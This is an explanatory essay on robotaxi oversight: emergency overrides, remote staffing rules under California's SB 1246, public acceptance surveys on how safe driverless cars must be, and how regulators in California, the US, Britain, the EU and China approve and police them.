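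The first and last of these powers also depend on a working network. After an earthquake, the override may be the only one that still works, since it needs just a person beside the car. But one firefighter can move only one car at a time, and Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi is harder to move than Waymo's cars because, unlike them, it has no steering wheel.

The voice link may face a legal challenge. The federal government sets safety standards for vehicle equipment, and the law firm Covington (2026) thinks California's design requirements could encroach on that authority.

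Texas also tightened its rules in 2026, after robotaxis blocked emergency crews there. According to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026), the new regulations require licensing and emergency response plans, and strengthen the state's oversight of fleets. A plan helps a fire crew more if it sets a limit that an officer can time, such as 30 seconds, because she would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to respond "promptly".

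### Should the law fix the number of staff?

An operator can have a fast telephone line and an emergency plan and still have too few people on duty. California state senator Dave Cortese tried to address this with a fixed ratio in his bill, SB 1246. The version that a committee considered in June 2026 would have required operators to have at least one remote employee for every five passenger robotaxis. A fleet of 3,000 would need 600 people instead of 70. In *No Driver, No Oversight*, Cortese's office promised to end the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles.

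An inspector can check a ratio by counting, and a ratio requires the company to have people in place before an emergency starts. In the power cut example, 600 people could easily have answered every request, even the harder ones. SEIU, the union that sponsored the bill, argued that the events of December 2025 showed existing arrangements were inadequate for the number of robotaxis already on the road. The union also had an interest in jobs, and wanted remote work to stay in the United States because robotaxis replace American drivers.

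The research behind the number five is less convincing. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) cites a study by Bogg and Birrell, which found that people supervising automated vehicles did best with five. They could cope with up to nine for a short time before they began to miss things, while those with only three tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for a problem. But Bogg and Birrell studied people who watch vehicles continuously, which Waymo's staff don't do. Someone who answers one-minute questions can serve far more cars than she could watch, so a legislature can't use the study to determine how many of these people a fleet needs.

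Opponents also argued that a ratio would soon be out of date. Waymo says its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves. At Motional, static obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by early 2026, after the cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding objects. A fixed ratio does not account for such progress. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association wanted legislators to wait and see how the 30-second rule worked. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) made a similar case, noting that the DMV had already spent a year taking public comments on its new rules.

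In an ordinary hour of the example, 575 of the 600 staff would have nothing to do. Bainbridge's work on automated plants suggests that they would lose skill and attention, and might not be much help when the lights went out.

The committee's analysis recommended removing the ratio. By the next hearing, on 1 July, the bill instead required companies to have enough remote staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further revised version, which contains no ratio and takes effect in July 2028.

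The final law requires companies to send a technician immediately when emergency officials ask for one, and to notify cities when a failure affects the whole fleet. If a car has no steering wheel or pedals, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, move it as an official directs, or switch it off. A company can be fined up to $10,000 for each car that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after officials request a technician, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

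Companies must also have enough "communications capacity" for the largest number of remote sessions they may need at once, according to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). This is closer to the right target than a ratio because it addresses peak demand rather than average demand. But a thousand connections are of little use if only 70 people are there to answer them. The DMV could test whether staffing is adequate by having a company simulate a power cut across its largest city, with the staff who happen to be on duty, and time how long the cars wait.

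### Keeping control out of the wrong hands

Anything that lets a firefighter or an employee stop a car might let somebody else stop it. Operators encrypt their connections and verify employees' identities before letting them connect to a vehicle. Waymo also limits each employee's account to the tasks they have trained for and logs their activity, which gives some protection against misuse by staff.

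A more basic protection is to limit what any message can make the car do. Aurora's trucks don't accept remote steering or braking from anyone, so an intruder who got into the system couldn't drive one. Tesla's remote driving is more useful for clearing a street, but it gives an intruder more to exploit. The speed limit and the car's own checks therefore protect against attackers as well as delay.

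A command to stop one car on a quiet street may need less protection than other commands because stopping there is safe, but a false command that stopped a whole fleet could cause a jam like the one in San Francisco. A false emergency-zone order could clear robotaxis from streets where people were waiting for them. Companies must verify such orders within two minutes. They could register fire and police departments in advance, so that nobody has to establish who the sender is during an emergency.

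The manual override needs a different balance between security and ease of use, because a firefighter who has never seen the car before must be able to use it in the dark. This means it can't be very hard for a thief to use either, but the risk is easier to accept because the thief has to be standing next to the car and can affect only that one. People in the street can already stop a robotaxi without special access, as activists in San Francisco did in 2023 by putting traffic cones on the hoods.

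## How safe must it be before people accept it?

*Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that 57% of adults across 29 countries would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. Some of these people might change their minds if the cars were safer, and psychologists have tried to measure how much safer they would have to be.

### Four or five times as safe

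*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent, 2020) describes four studies in China and South Korea. In the first, interviewers approached people in public places, and 1,048 gave usable answers. About half judged the risks of human-driven cars, and the rest judged the same risks for self-driving cars. A typical item described roads on which one person in every 10,000 dies in a crash each year. Participants chose whether they would never accept that risk, find it hard to accept, find it easy to accept or fully accept it. They judged eight frequencies each of death, injury and property damage.

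The researchers worked out how rare a harm had to be before a given share of people accepted it, rather than asking people to name a multiple such as "five times as safe", which would have invited a guess. Half the South Koreans accepted human-driven cars that killed one person in 100,000 a year, but for half to accept self-driving cars, the rate had to fall to about one in 450,000. On average across several levels of acceptance, people wanted self-driving cars to cause 5.5 times fewer deaths than human-driven cars in South Korea and 4.7 times fewer in China. They were less demanding about injuries, wanting 4.0 times fewer in South Korea and 2.4 times fewer in China.

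The other studies asked students to imagine a taxi ride and rate it from 1 to 10. The table combines two Korean studies, one with 273 students and a later one in which 120 people rated a safer self-driving taxi.

| Average rating | Human driver of average safety | Self-driving taxi, equally safe | Self-driving taxi, five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and dread | 3.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the driving | 6.2 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
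| Acceptance of the risk | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Willingness to ride | 6.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |

At equal safety, people trusted the self-driving taxi less, and their lower trust statistically accounted for their lower acceptance of its risk. Fear didn't account for that lower acceptance, although it mattered more than trust in whether they wanted to ride. A study of 292 Chinese students also linked lower acceptance to trust, not fear. But the students rated trust and acceptance at the same time, so the link doesn't prove that distrust came first, because someone who dislikes the idea of a driverless taxi could rate it low on everything.

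Liu and colleagues say the last column confirms that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they never tested a taxi only twice as safe, which might have done nearly as well. Their samples were also unrepresentative and mostly young. South Koreans are more comfortable with driverless cars than most of the nationalities that Bautista and colleagues compare, so people elsewhere might demand more safety.

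Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, making them about 5.6 times as safe by that measure. If people only wanted a car four or five times as safe as a human driver, Waymo's injury record would already satisfy them, though its cars haven't driven far enough to show the same for deaths.

### Better than the average driver

In three studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021, *How safe is safe enough?*) also found that people demand extremely high levels of safety from self-driving cars. They attribute this partly to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it outperforms people, and partly to most people's belief that they drive better than average. People who believe this would expect a car that is only as safe as the average driver to be less safe than their own driving.

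This belief is often wrong. In a 1981 study, Ola Svenson asked American and Swedish students to rank their driving against that of the others in their group, and 88% of the Americans put themselves in the safer half. *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows* (Huseyin, 2025) describes a survey of British drivers in which 73% said they would trust their own judgement more than the car's systems.

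A careful driver can still have good reason to ask for more than the average. Suppose that careful drivers cover 90% of all miles and have one injury crash per million miles. People who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones cover the other 10% and have ten. The average is then

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 crashes per million miles

A robotaxi that only matched this average would nearly double a careful driver's risk. It would have to be 1.9 times as safe as the average to be as safe as she is. In this example, nine-tenths of the driving is safer than average, because a few dangerous drivers push the average up. Svenson's students, however, were claiming to belong to the safer half of their group, and no more than half of them could be right.

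These figures are invented, but they suggest that a careful driver can more easily justify asking for a car that is perhaps twice as safe as the average driver than one that is four or five times as safe. The higher figure would be justified on these grounds alone only if the dangerous tenth of drivers crashed about 30 to 40 times as often as everyone else. The careful driver's advantage is also smaller than her skill suggests, because a drunk driver can hit her however well she drives.

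The calculation doesn't apply to everyone. A cyclist shares the road with drunk drivers as well as careful ones, so the average is roughly the right standard for her if robotaxis replace an ordinary mix of drivers.

### A little control

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to rely on software when they could adjust its output, even slightly. Participants predicted students' scores on a standardized test and earned more for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model that they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. In a second study, almost as many people chose the model when the limit was two points as when it was ten. People who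 could make adjustments also predicted better, because more of them relied on the model.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the experiment online and, with some difficulty, mostly reproduced the result. They also found that letting people choose the learning algorithm made them more willing to rely on the forecasts, but letting them choose what information it used did not. Giving people control over both the method and the final forecast worked no better than giving them control over just one.

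In a robotaxi, the closest equivalent to a two-point adjustment might be choosing which side of the street to stop on or asking for a gentler ride. These choices leave the safety-critical decisions to the software. A stop button is different because passengers will hardly ever use it. It directly improves safety only when something goes wrong, such as when a passenger smells smoke or her child is ill, but it may reassure passengers on every trip.

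Reassurance can also make people safer indirectly. If a stop button persuades a nervous passenger to take a robotaxi instead of a more dangerous human-driven taxi, it reduces her risk even if she never presses it. But the button would also persuade people to take a robotaxi that was more dangerous than a human driver. The forecasting experiments involved no physical danger, so the effect may be weaker in a moving car. It would be unwise to count reassurance as a safety benefit before the car has a good safety record, and a company that advertises a stop button should state how long the car takes to stop.

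### What people tell pollsters

In a survey by AAA, the American motoring association, 53% of drivers said they would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (2025) reports that six in ten drivers in the same survey were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13% would trust one, up from 9% a year earlier. The survey covered 888 adults, according to Kelley Blue Book, so the four-point rise might be due to chance.

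AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) covers a longer period, using a nationally representative survey of about 2,000 people a year. Over those years, drivers became more comfortable with the idea of fully automated trains and subways and less comfortable with fully automated taxis, buses and private cars. The survey asked about level 5 vehicles, which could drive anywhere at any time. No robotaxi can do this, so people were judging a more capable vehicle than a Waymo.

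Drivers' trust in level 2 systems rose over the same period, while their trust in levels 4 and 5 fell, although IIHS found no convincing safety benefit from level 2 systems in Nissan and BMW cars. In 2025, 81% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a level 5 vehicle might malfunction, compared with 47% for level 2. Many drivers probably think they would catch a level 2 system's mistakes.

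Among the 316 drivers who answered the survey near both the beginning and the end of the period, the share who would feel most comfortable owning a level 4 or 5 vehicle fell from about 34% to 25%. These drivers may not represent the whole country, but the fall shows that some of them changed their minds.

YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most uneasy of the eight nationalities, with 73% uncomfortable about driverless cars. Safety is only part of the reason. Their greatest fear is job losses, according to Jervis (2026) in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, and a better crash record would not ease that fear.

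### Why trains are different

A driverless metro train runs on separate tracks, which keep out most of what makes driving difficult. It doesn't have to predict what a cyclist will do, and its control system monitors where the other trains are. If something goes wrong, the train can usually stop without anything running into it. The separation also means it endangers few people who haven't chosen to board it.

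An older survey by the law firm Kennedys, whose results London Loves Business also published, found large differences between places in how much people prefer driverless trains to driverless taxis. This suggests that tracks aren't the whole explanation, since the margin should then be similar everywhere.

| Place | Comfortable with driverless trains | Comfortable with driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
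| Singapore | 58% | 29% |
| Hong Kong | 32% | 15% |
| Australia | 36% | 25% |
| United Kingdom | 31% | 23% |
| China | 59% | 55% |
| United States | 28% | 25% |

Singapore opened its first driverless metro line in 2003, so many people there had used one, while few Americans had. Familiarity may matter as well as running on tracks. Few Britons were comfortable, which surprised Kennedys because London's Victoria line has been automatic since the 1960s. That line still has a driver in the cab, though, and most Britons don't live in London. More recently, YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving technology* found that most Londoners would be comfortable on self-driving trains, especially with a member of staff on board.

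Neither explanation fully accounts for the American trend. Trains had separate tracks the whole time from 2019 to 2025, so tracks can explain why people prefer driverless trains but not why the preference grew. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suggests that news coverage made people warier of driverless cars, and mentions robotaxis that passed stopped school buses and drove through active police scenes. This might explain why comfort with road vehicles fell, but not why comfort with trains rose.

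### What changes people's minds?

The clearest sign that crash news affects opinion is the rise in fear soon after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) reports that the share of drivers too afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle rose from 63% to 73% that spring. The share was still 71% in a later AAA survey, described in *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*.

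Later figures fit this pattern less well. According to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, the share of respondents afraid of self-driving vehicles rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then dipped to 66% in 2024. AAA pointed to well-publicised incidents, but it published the 68% figure in March 2023, seven months before a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian under it in San Francisco. The 2024 survey came after that crash, yet fear was slightly lower. News about other things, perhaps driver assistance or AI in general, may have caused much of the 2023 rise.

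Riding in a robotaxi might reassure people. An AAA spokesman recalled that by the end of his first ride he felt like any other passenger, though that is only one person's experience. Most Americans haven't tried one. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults in early 2026 and found that about one in fourteen had taken a ride. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 people surveyed had recently used a driverless service.

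People who already trust self-driving cars are more likely to try them, so comparing riders with everyone else wouldn't show whether riding builds trust. An early AAA survey in Automotive Fleet has the same problem. Drivers whose cars had semi-autonomous features were 75% more likely to trust self-driving technology, but they may have bought those features because they liked the technology. A fair test would offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers, then compare the two halves' opinions.

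Publishing safety data may help if people believe the data. The Koreans who read that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as a human driver rated their willingness to ride about a point higher than those who read that it was equally safe. But the researchers told participants to assume the safety claim was true, whereas a company has to convince people who know it has a financial interest. Shariff and colleagues found that the attitudes behind high safety demands were hard to change.

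Bryan Reimer advises companies to be open about their cars' limits, but a survey from J.D. Power and an MIT consortium suggests that this may not be enough to win trust. Pavlov reports in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* that the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, while their confidence in it didn't change. Reimer could still be right, though, because knowing a definition is very different from knowing a car's limits.

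Independent oversight is popular. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. But people who want oversight may still refuse to ride once they have it. Researchers could test whether oversight increases acceptance by showing two groups the same crash record, telling only one group that an independent body had checked it, and comparing how many people in each would accept the car.

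### Saying no and riding anyway

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week in the United States, even though most American drivers surveyed by AAA say they wouldn't choose a robotaxi. The company needs only a minority of people as customers, and even one in fourteen American adults is roughly 19 million people.

A person can also dislike robotaxis and still use them. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that in 2026 Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while more would consider using it. When YouGov asked 1,000 British adults to choose between taxis of equal cost and convenience, 85% wanted a human driver and 6% a driverless car, but real taxis are seldom equally cheap and convenient.

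Ridership figures also leave out people who share the streets with robotaxis but don't ride in them, and those people have to express their opinion through politicians and regulators.

### Should regulators wait for a safer car?

Waiting for self-driving cars to become much safer than human drivers may lead to more deaths. Kalra and Groves compared allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to Liu and colleagues, Kalra and Groves predicted that the earlier start could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 years, and in some cases more than half a million over 30. Part of the reason is that engineers need experience with cars on the road to make them safer.

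The opposing argument is that early crashes could turn people against the technology. Liu and others found that people judge a self-driving car's crash to be more severe than an identical crash by an ordinary car. If the public demanded a ban in response to early crashes, an early start could delay the arrival of safer cars.

Suppose, as a rough example, that 40,000 people a year die on a country's roads, and that self-driving cars could take over a tenth of the driving, which accounts for 4,000 of those deaths. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year, and cars five times as safe would save 3,200. Allowing the 10% safer cars on the road five years before the much safer cars are ready would save 2,000 lives. But if a backlash then kept all self-driving cars off the road for more than about seven and a half months after the much safer cars were ready, more lives would be lost than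 the early start had saved. If experience on the road instead brought the much safer cars forward by a year, it would save another 2,800 lives, because self-driving cars would save 3,200 that year instead of 400.

Nobody knows which effect is larger, and the AAA surveys are too crude to settle it. Fear rose after the Tempe crash, but testing continued elsewhere and robotaxi services later grew. Cruise stopped driverless operations in 2023, while Waymo kept expanding. These cases suggest that a backlash may hurt one company more than the whole industry, though a country less enthusiastic about the technology might react differently.

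Survey answers may also be a poor basis for the standard. The risk of death that half the Koreans accepted from human-driven cars was about an eighth of the actual risk on their roads, and for the Chinese participants it was about a ninetieth. A regulator who took these answers literally would have to ban human drivers. When they need to get to work, people evidently tolerate much more risk than they say they will. Liu and colleagues think a middle ground may be necessary, and they don't intend their findings for immediate use in regulation.

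A passenger who wants a car ten times as safe as a human driver can refuse to ride until she gets one, so a regulator needn't impose her standard on everyone else. A cyclist can't opt out of sharing the road with robotaxis, so her objection deserves more weight. But if robotaxis would injure fewer cyclists than the drivers they replace, keeping them off the road because she objects would put her in more danger.

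Reimer accepts human drivers as a starting point but told Sataua that if robotaxis are going to expand, "it's gotta be magnitudes safer". One argument for this is that people notice the number of crashes more than the rate. If Waymo increases its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 and each car drives as much and as safely as now, there will be five times as many injuries. To keep the number constant, the cars would have to become five times as safe. That would be a poor legal requirement, since it would stop a company from replacing dangerous human driving just because it had already replaced a lot of it. But it may be right as a prediction of what the public will tolerate.

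A large margin makes most sense when there is little evidence. If a company estimates from limited mileage that its cars are 10% safer than human drivers, they could easily be more dangerous. A regulator who requires a bigger difference is less likely to approve a dangerous car by mistake. This reason for waiting gets weaker as the cars drive more miles, whether or not people become less afraid.

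## Who should decide that it is safe enough?

A regulator can require a margin of safety only if the law lets it keep a car off the road. California's DMV has that power, but the federal regulator, NHTSA, has no standard for how well a driverless car must drive. Arrangements for deciding whether a car is safe enough also differ in what evidence the decision-maker sees, whether the decision comes before or after the car carries passengers, and who is responsible when the car fails.

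| System | Who judges | On what evidence | When | Who answers for failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The DMV | Test miles, a described safety case, regular data | Before each stage, and afterwards | The company holding the permit |
| US federal law | The manufacturer, whom NHTSA can check | The manufacturer's own tests of equipment | Mostly afterwards | The manufacturer, through recalls and lawsuits |
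| Britain's 2024 Act | The transport secretary | Proof that the car drives itself safely and legally | Before and afterwards | An authorised company, though an insurer pays victims first |
| European Union | A national approval authority | Documents, audits and witnessed tests | Mostly before | The manufacturer and the vehicle's insurer |

### California's staged permits

California requires a company to earn three permits in turn, for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. Under the April 2026 rules, a company must drive 50,000 miles in each testing stage for ordinary-sized cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation reported that by June 2026, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver, but only six had received one for driverless testing and three for driverless commercial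 service.

The test mileage is a low bar. A car with injury crashes at the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, 3.77 per million miles, would have an 83% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without one. By the 3/*n* rule, even completing both stages with no injury crashes shows only that the car's rate is probably below 30 per million miles, eight times the benchmark. The test miles can rule out very dangerous cars, but the rest of the evidence that a car is safe enough has to come from the safety case.

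The California DMV evaluates the safety case itself and can hire outside experts to help. It asks companies to describe how their evidence supports the case but doesn't require them to submit all of the evidence, which it says may be "highly technical and voluminous". That is understandable, but a company can easily leave an unfavorable test result out of its description.

Before granting a commercial permit, the DMV must find that the car poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Covington points out that the rules never define that phrase. The DMV can therefore adjust its standard as the technology improves, but a cyclist can't find out how much risk it has accepted on her behalf.

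Companies must keep sending data after launch. The DMV used to collect reports of disengagements in testing, including every time a test driver took over as a precaution. It dropped them because they showed little about safety and could make a company with cautious test drivers look worse than one with reckless drivers. Companies now report mileage, system failures and immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive it away or retrieve it. They must state how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars stopped at once. Previously, the DMV learned of such incidents only from the news and social media.

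A police officer who sees a driverless car run a red light can now write a "notice of noncompliance" to the company. The officer leaves it with the car's registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer thinks the driving could have injured someone. The rules set no penalty for a notice. They also don't require the police to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on companies to report their own offences. Having the police send a copy directly to the DMV would end that dependence at little expense.

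The DMV's other new powers are more useful, because a regulator with only a drastic penalty may put off using it until somebody has been badly hurt. In August 2023, when Cruise's robotaxis were blocking emergency crews, the DMV could only suspend or revoke the company's permit. It didn't want to go that far, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. The DMV can now order a smaller fleet, or restrict where, when, how fast and in what weather the cars drive, as it did when it took Waymo off the freeways.

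State and federal regulators can treat the same fault very differently. In October 2021, the software in a Pony.ai test car mistook a tiny rounding error for a fault in the car's location and shut down. Within 2.5 seconds, the car hit a road divider and a sign. The state DMV pulled the company's permit and later restored it on condition that a safety driver was aboard. NHTSA handled the fault as a recall of three vehicles and accepted the company's corrected code as a sufficient remedy.

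### Self-certification and exemptions

Federal law relies heavily on recalls because NHTSA doesn't approve cars before they go on sale. It writes standards for equipment, and each manufacturer certifies that its cars meet them. NHTSA can investigate afterwards, and if a car has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it and fix it for free. For a robotaxi, the fix is often a software update. In July 2026 NHTSA told developers to stop their cars from interfering with emergency crews, and Zoox then recalled its whole fleet of 105 cars because they might not detect heavy smoke, according to Carrier Management (2026).

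The federal standards have detailed rules for brakes and mirrors but don't test whether a car can recognise a child. Zoox's robotaxi does not meet several of them because it has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA (2026) exempted it from parts of eight standards between 31 July 2026 and 31 July 2028, after finding it at least as safe overall as a compliant car. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its cars operate and keep its remote staff in the United States. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption, and will expand what the cars may do as the technology matures. Zoox still needs state permits to charge for rides in California, as InsideEVs notes.

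NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said Zoox's equipment outperformed that of a compliant car, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system worked properly. An exemption application about wipers and mirrors therefore gave NHTSA a way to supervise driving. NHTSA can't supervise a Waymo this way, because a car that keeps its steering wheel needs no exemption. It makes little sense for federal scrutiny of a car's driving to depend on whether the car has an unused steering wheel.

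Tesla tried to avoid the exemption process. It certified that its Cybercab, which also lacks permanently attached controls, meets every applicable standard, and began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an investigation of about 1,000 vehicles the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) examines how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to such a car. One could reasonably argue that a rule about a driver's mirrors is pointless in a car with no driver. But if Tesla may decide that itself, it avoids the fleet limit and reporting conditions that Zoox accepted.

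Zoox had also self-certified its vehicles in 2022, and NHTSA's inquiry into that took about three years. NHTSA closed the inquiry when it granted Zoox an earlier exemption for demonstration rides, and required the company to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met all the standards, according to Just Auto. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the existing standards stay in force while NHTSA rewrites them, so the Cybercab can't simply rely on the future ones.

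NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* suggests that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once the equipment standards allow for cars without drivers. NHTSA would then lose the conditions it attaches to those exemptions. The agency also plans the first federal standards for how well automated vehicles drive, which Morrison expects by the end of the Trump administration in January 2029. But the research consortium meant to inform them has three years of funding, which would last until mid-2029. If the equipment standards change before the driving standards are in place, there may be a period when NHTSA can do little about a robotaxi that drives badly until it can show a defect.

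### What Congress has and hasn't done

Congress could give NHTSA clearer powers, but the main bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, had stalled by the summer of 2026. It would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of automated vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February. Smart Cities Dive reports that the bill would limit what states and cities can regulate, and that one of its two original sponsors, Debbie Dingell, voted against it.

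A bill on trucks did better, passing in committee by 62–2 in May (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), although the title of that article, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, suggests a vote of the full House. The BUILD America 250 Act, a large highway bill, would require makers of driverless trucks to show through a safety case that their vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write the standard. In mid-July the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026) still described the bill as a proposal. The department's national strategy, published in September, also lists the first standards for automated driving as an aim, according to its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

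Companies want one national rule because a truck crossing five states may otherwise have to satisfy five regulators. Michael Brooks (2026) of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress that the SELF DRIVE Act claimed federal authority too broadly. Both concerns are legitimate. If Congress removed California's power to judge automated driving before NHTSA had its own standard, companies would be left to judge the driving of their own vehicles.

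### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a clearer standard for self-driving cars than California's "unreasonable risk". It requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver. The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall.

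To get authorisation, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, must put itself forward as the "authorised self-driving entity" and take responsibility for how the car drives. Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix a problem, or suspend the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it hides or falsifies safety information, and the penalties are heavier if someone is killed or seriously injured as a result.

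The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, including speeding, while the system is engaged. She remains responsible for things such as insuring the car and making sure that children wear seat belts. She becomes responsible for the driving again if the car signals her to take over and she has had enough time to do so. This is fairer than leaving all the blame with whoever is nearest the wheel, but a dispute may depend on whether she had enough time. When no one is in the driver's seat, a separately licensed operator must oversee the journey.

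Britain separates investigation from blame, as it already does for air crashes. The Act provides for inspectors who find out why an incident happened, so that others can prevent the next one, but who don't decide who is liable. Engineers may speak more openly to them than to a prosecutor. Victims don't have to wait for the inspectors, because under a 2018 Act the insurer pays for injuries that a self-driving car causes and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

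Most of this still lacks detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so drivers can't yet rely on the immunity. It also planned to let companies run small taxi and bus services without safety drivers from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme. The local licensing authority must consent to a taxi service, which gives a city a say that California's cities lack.

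### Approval in Europe, at the UN and in China

European countries approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. A manufacturer chooses a national authority, such as Germany's, and a technical service tests the vehicle and audits the company's safety procedures. An approval from one country is valid throughout the European Union, but it doesn't determine where a robotaxi may operate. Under a 2021 German law, for example, a regional authority must also approve the operating area.

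The EU adopted approval rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022 and limited each type of car to 1,500 vehicles a year. The rules include an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would have to run for 30 million hours without a death to show that it probably met this target. That would take 1,500 cars, each running ten hours a day, about five and a half years. The authority therefore has to base its approval on an argument that the car is safe, as California does, but it has a numerical target to judge that argument against.

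Many of Europe's technical rules come from a United Nations forum in Geneva. Its Regulation 157, on level 3 lane-keeping systems, took effect in January 2021, seven months after the forum adopted it. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to the forum for a vote that June. The draft would require manufacturers to have their safety management audited, present a safety case, pass tests, and monitor their vehicles in service. If the forum adopted it in June and it followed the same timetable as Regulation 157, it would take effect in about January 2027. The United States doesn't take part in the UN's system of mutual approvals, so American manufacturers would still certify their own cars at home.

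The EU has also changed its liability law. Under a directive that countries must apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and a victim must prove that it was defective, but not that its maker was careless. A court can presume the defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

In China, the industry ministry decides which models may enter the market, while cities license robotaxi services in stages. In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two level 3 cars for use on specified roads, one at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Shenzhen's 2022 rules make the owner or manager of a driverless car liable for accidents it causes, and let them recover the cost from the manufacturer if a defect was the cause. Regulators may see a lot of evidence, but they publish so little that outsiders can't judge their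 decisions.

### One car in California and Britain

Suppose a company fits its driving software to an ordinary electric car, and the car's true rate is 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1 for careful drivers and 1.9 for the average driver. In California, the DMV could reasonably decide that the car poses no unreasonable risk because it is safer than the average driver. Under the British Act, once it is fully in force, the transport secretary ought to refuse to authorise the car because its crash rate is 50% higher than a careful driver's.

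But neither regulator knows the true rate. After California's 100,000 test miles, the car will probably have had no injury crashes, and neither would a much better car or a somewhat worse one. After 20 million miles, it might have had 30 injury crashes, with a 95% interval from 20 to 43. Careful drivers would have had 20, so the British regulator could only just conclude that the car is less safe than they are. Average drivers would have had 38, so the DMV still couldn't be confident that the car is safer than they are. Both regulators might therefore let the car start operating and disagree about it only years later.

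The outcomes differ sooner if the car breaks a cyclist's leg. In Britain, the insurer pays her once it is clear that the self-driving car caused the injury. In California, the company must already have shown that it can pay damages, but unless it settles, she may have to prove in court that the car was defective or the company was careless. That could require expert witnesses and access to the software. A British inspector could publish the cause so that other companies can learn from it, while a Californian settlement might keep it secret.

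### Approval in advance or correction afterwards

Advance approval protects people who would otherwise be hurt before a recall. It also comes when refusal is easiest, before thousands of people depend on the service and investors have paid for the cars. But proving that the cars are safe may require miles of driving that a company can get only by launching, and people may die because of the delay. An approval also goes out of date when the software changes.

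Correcting faults after deployment is quite a good policy for a small fleet but a poor one for a large fleet. Suppose a hidden fault causes one serious injury per million miles, and it takes 60 days to recognise the fault and stop the cars. If each car drives 140 miles a day, the average for Waymo's cars, a fleet of 100 would cause less than one such injury in that time, while a fleet of 4,000 would cause about 34.

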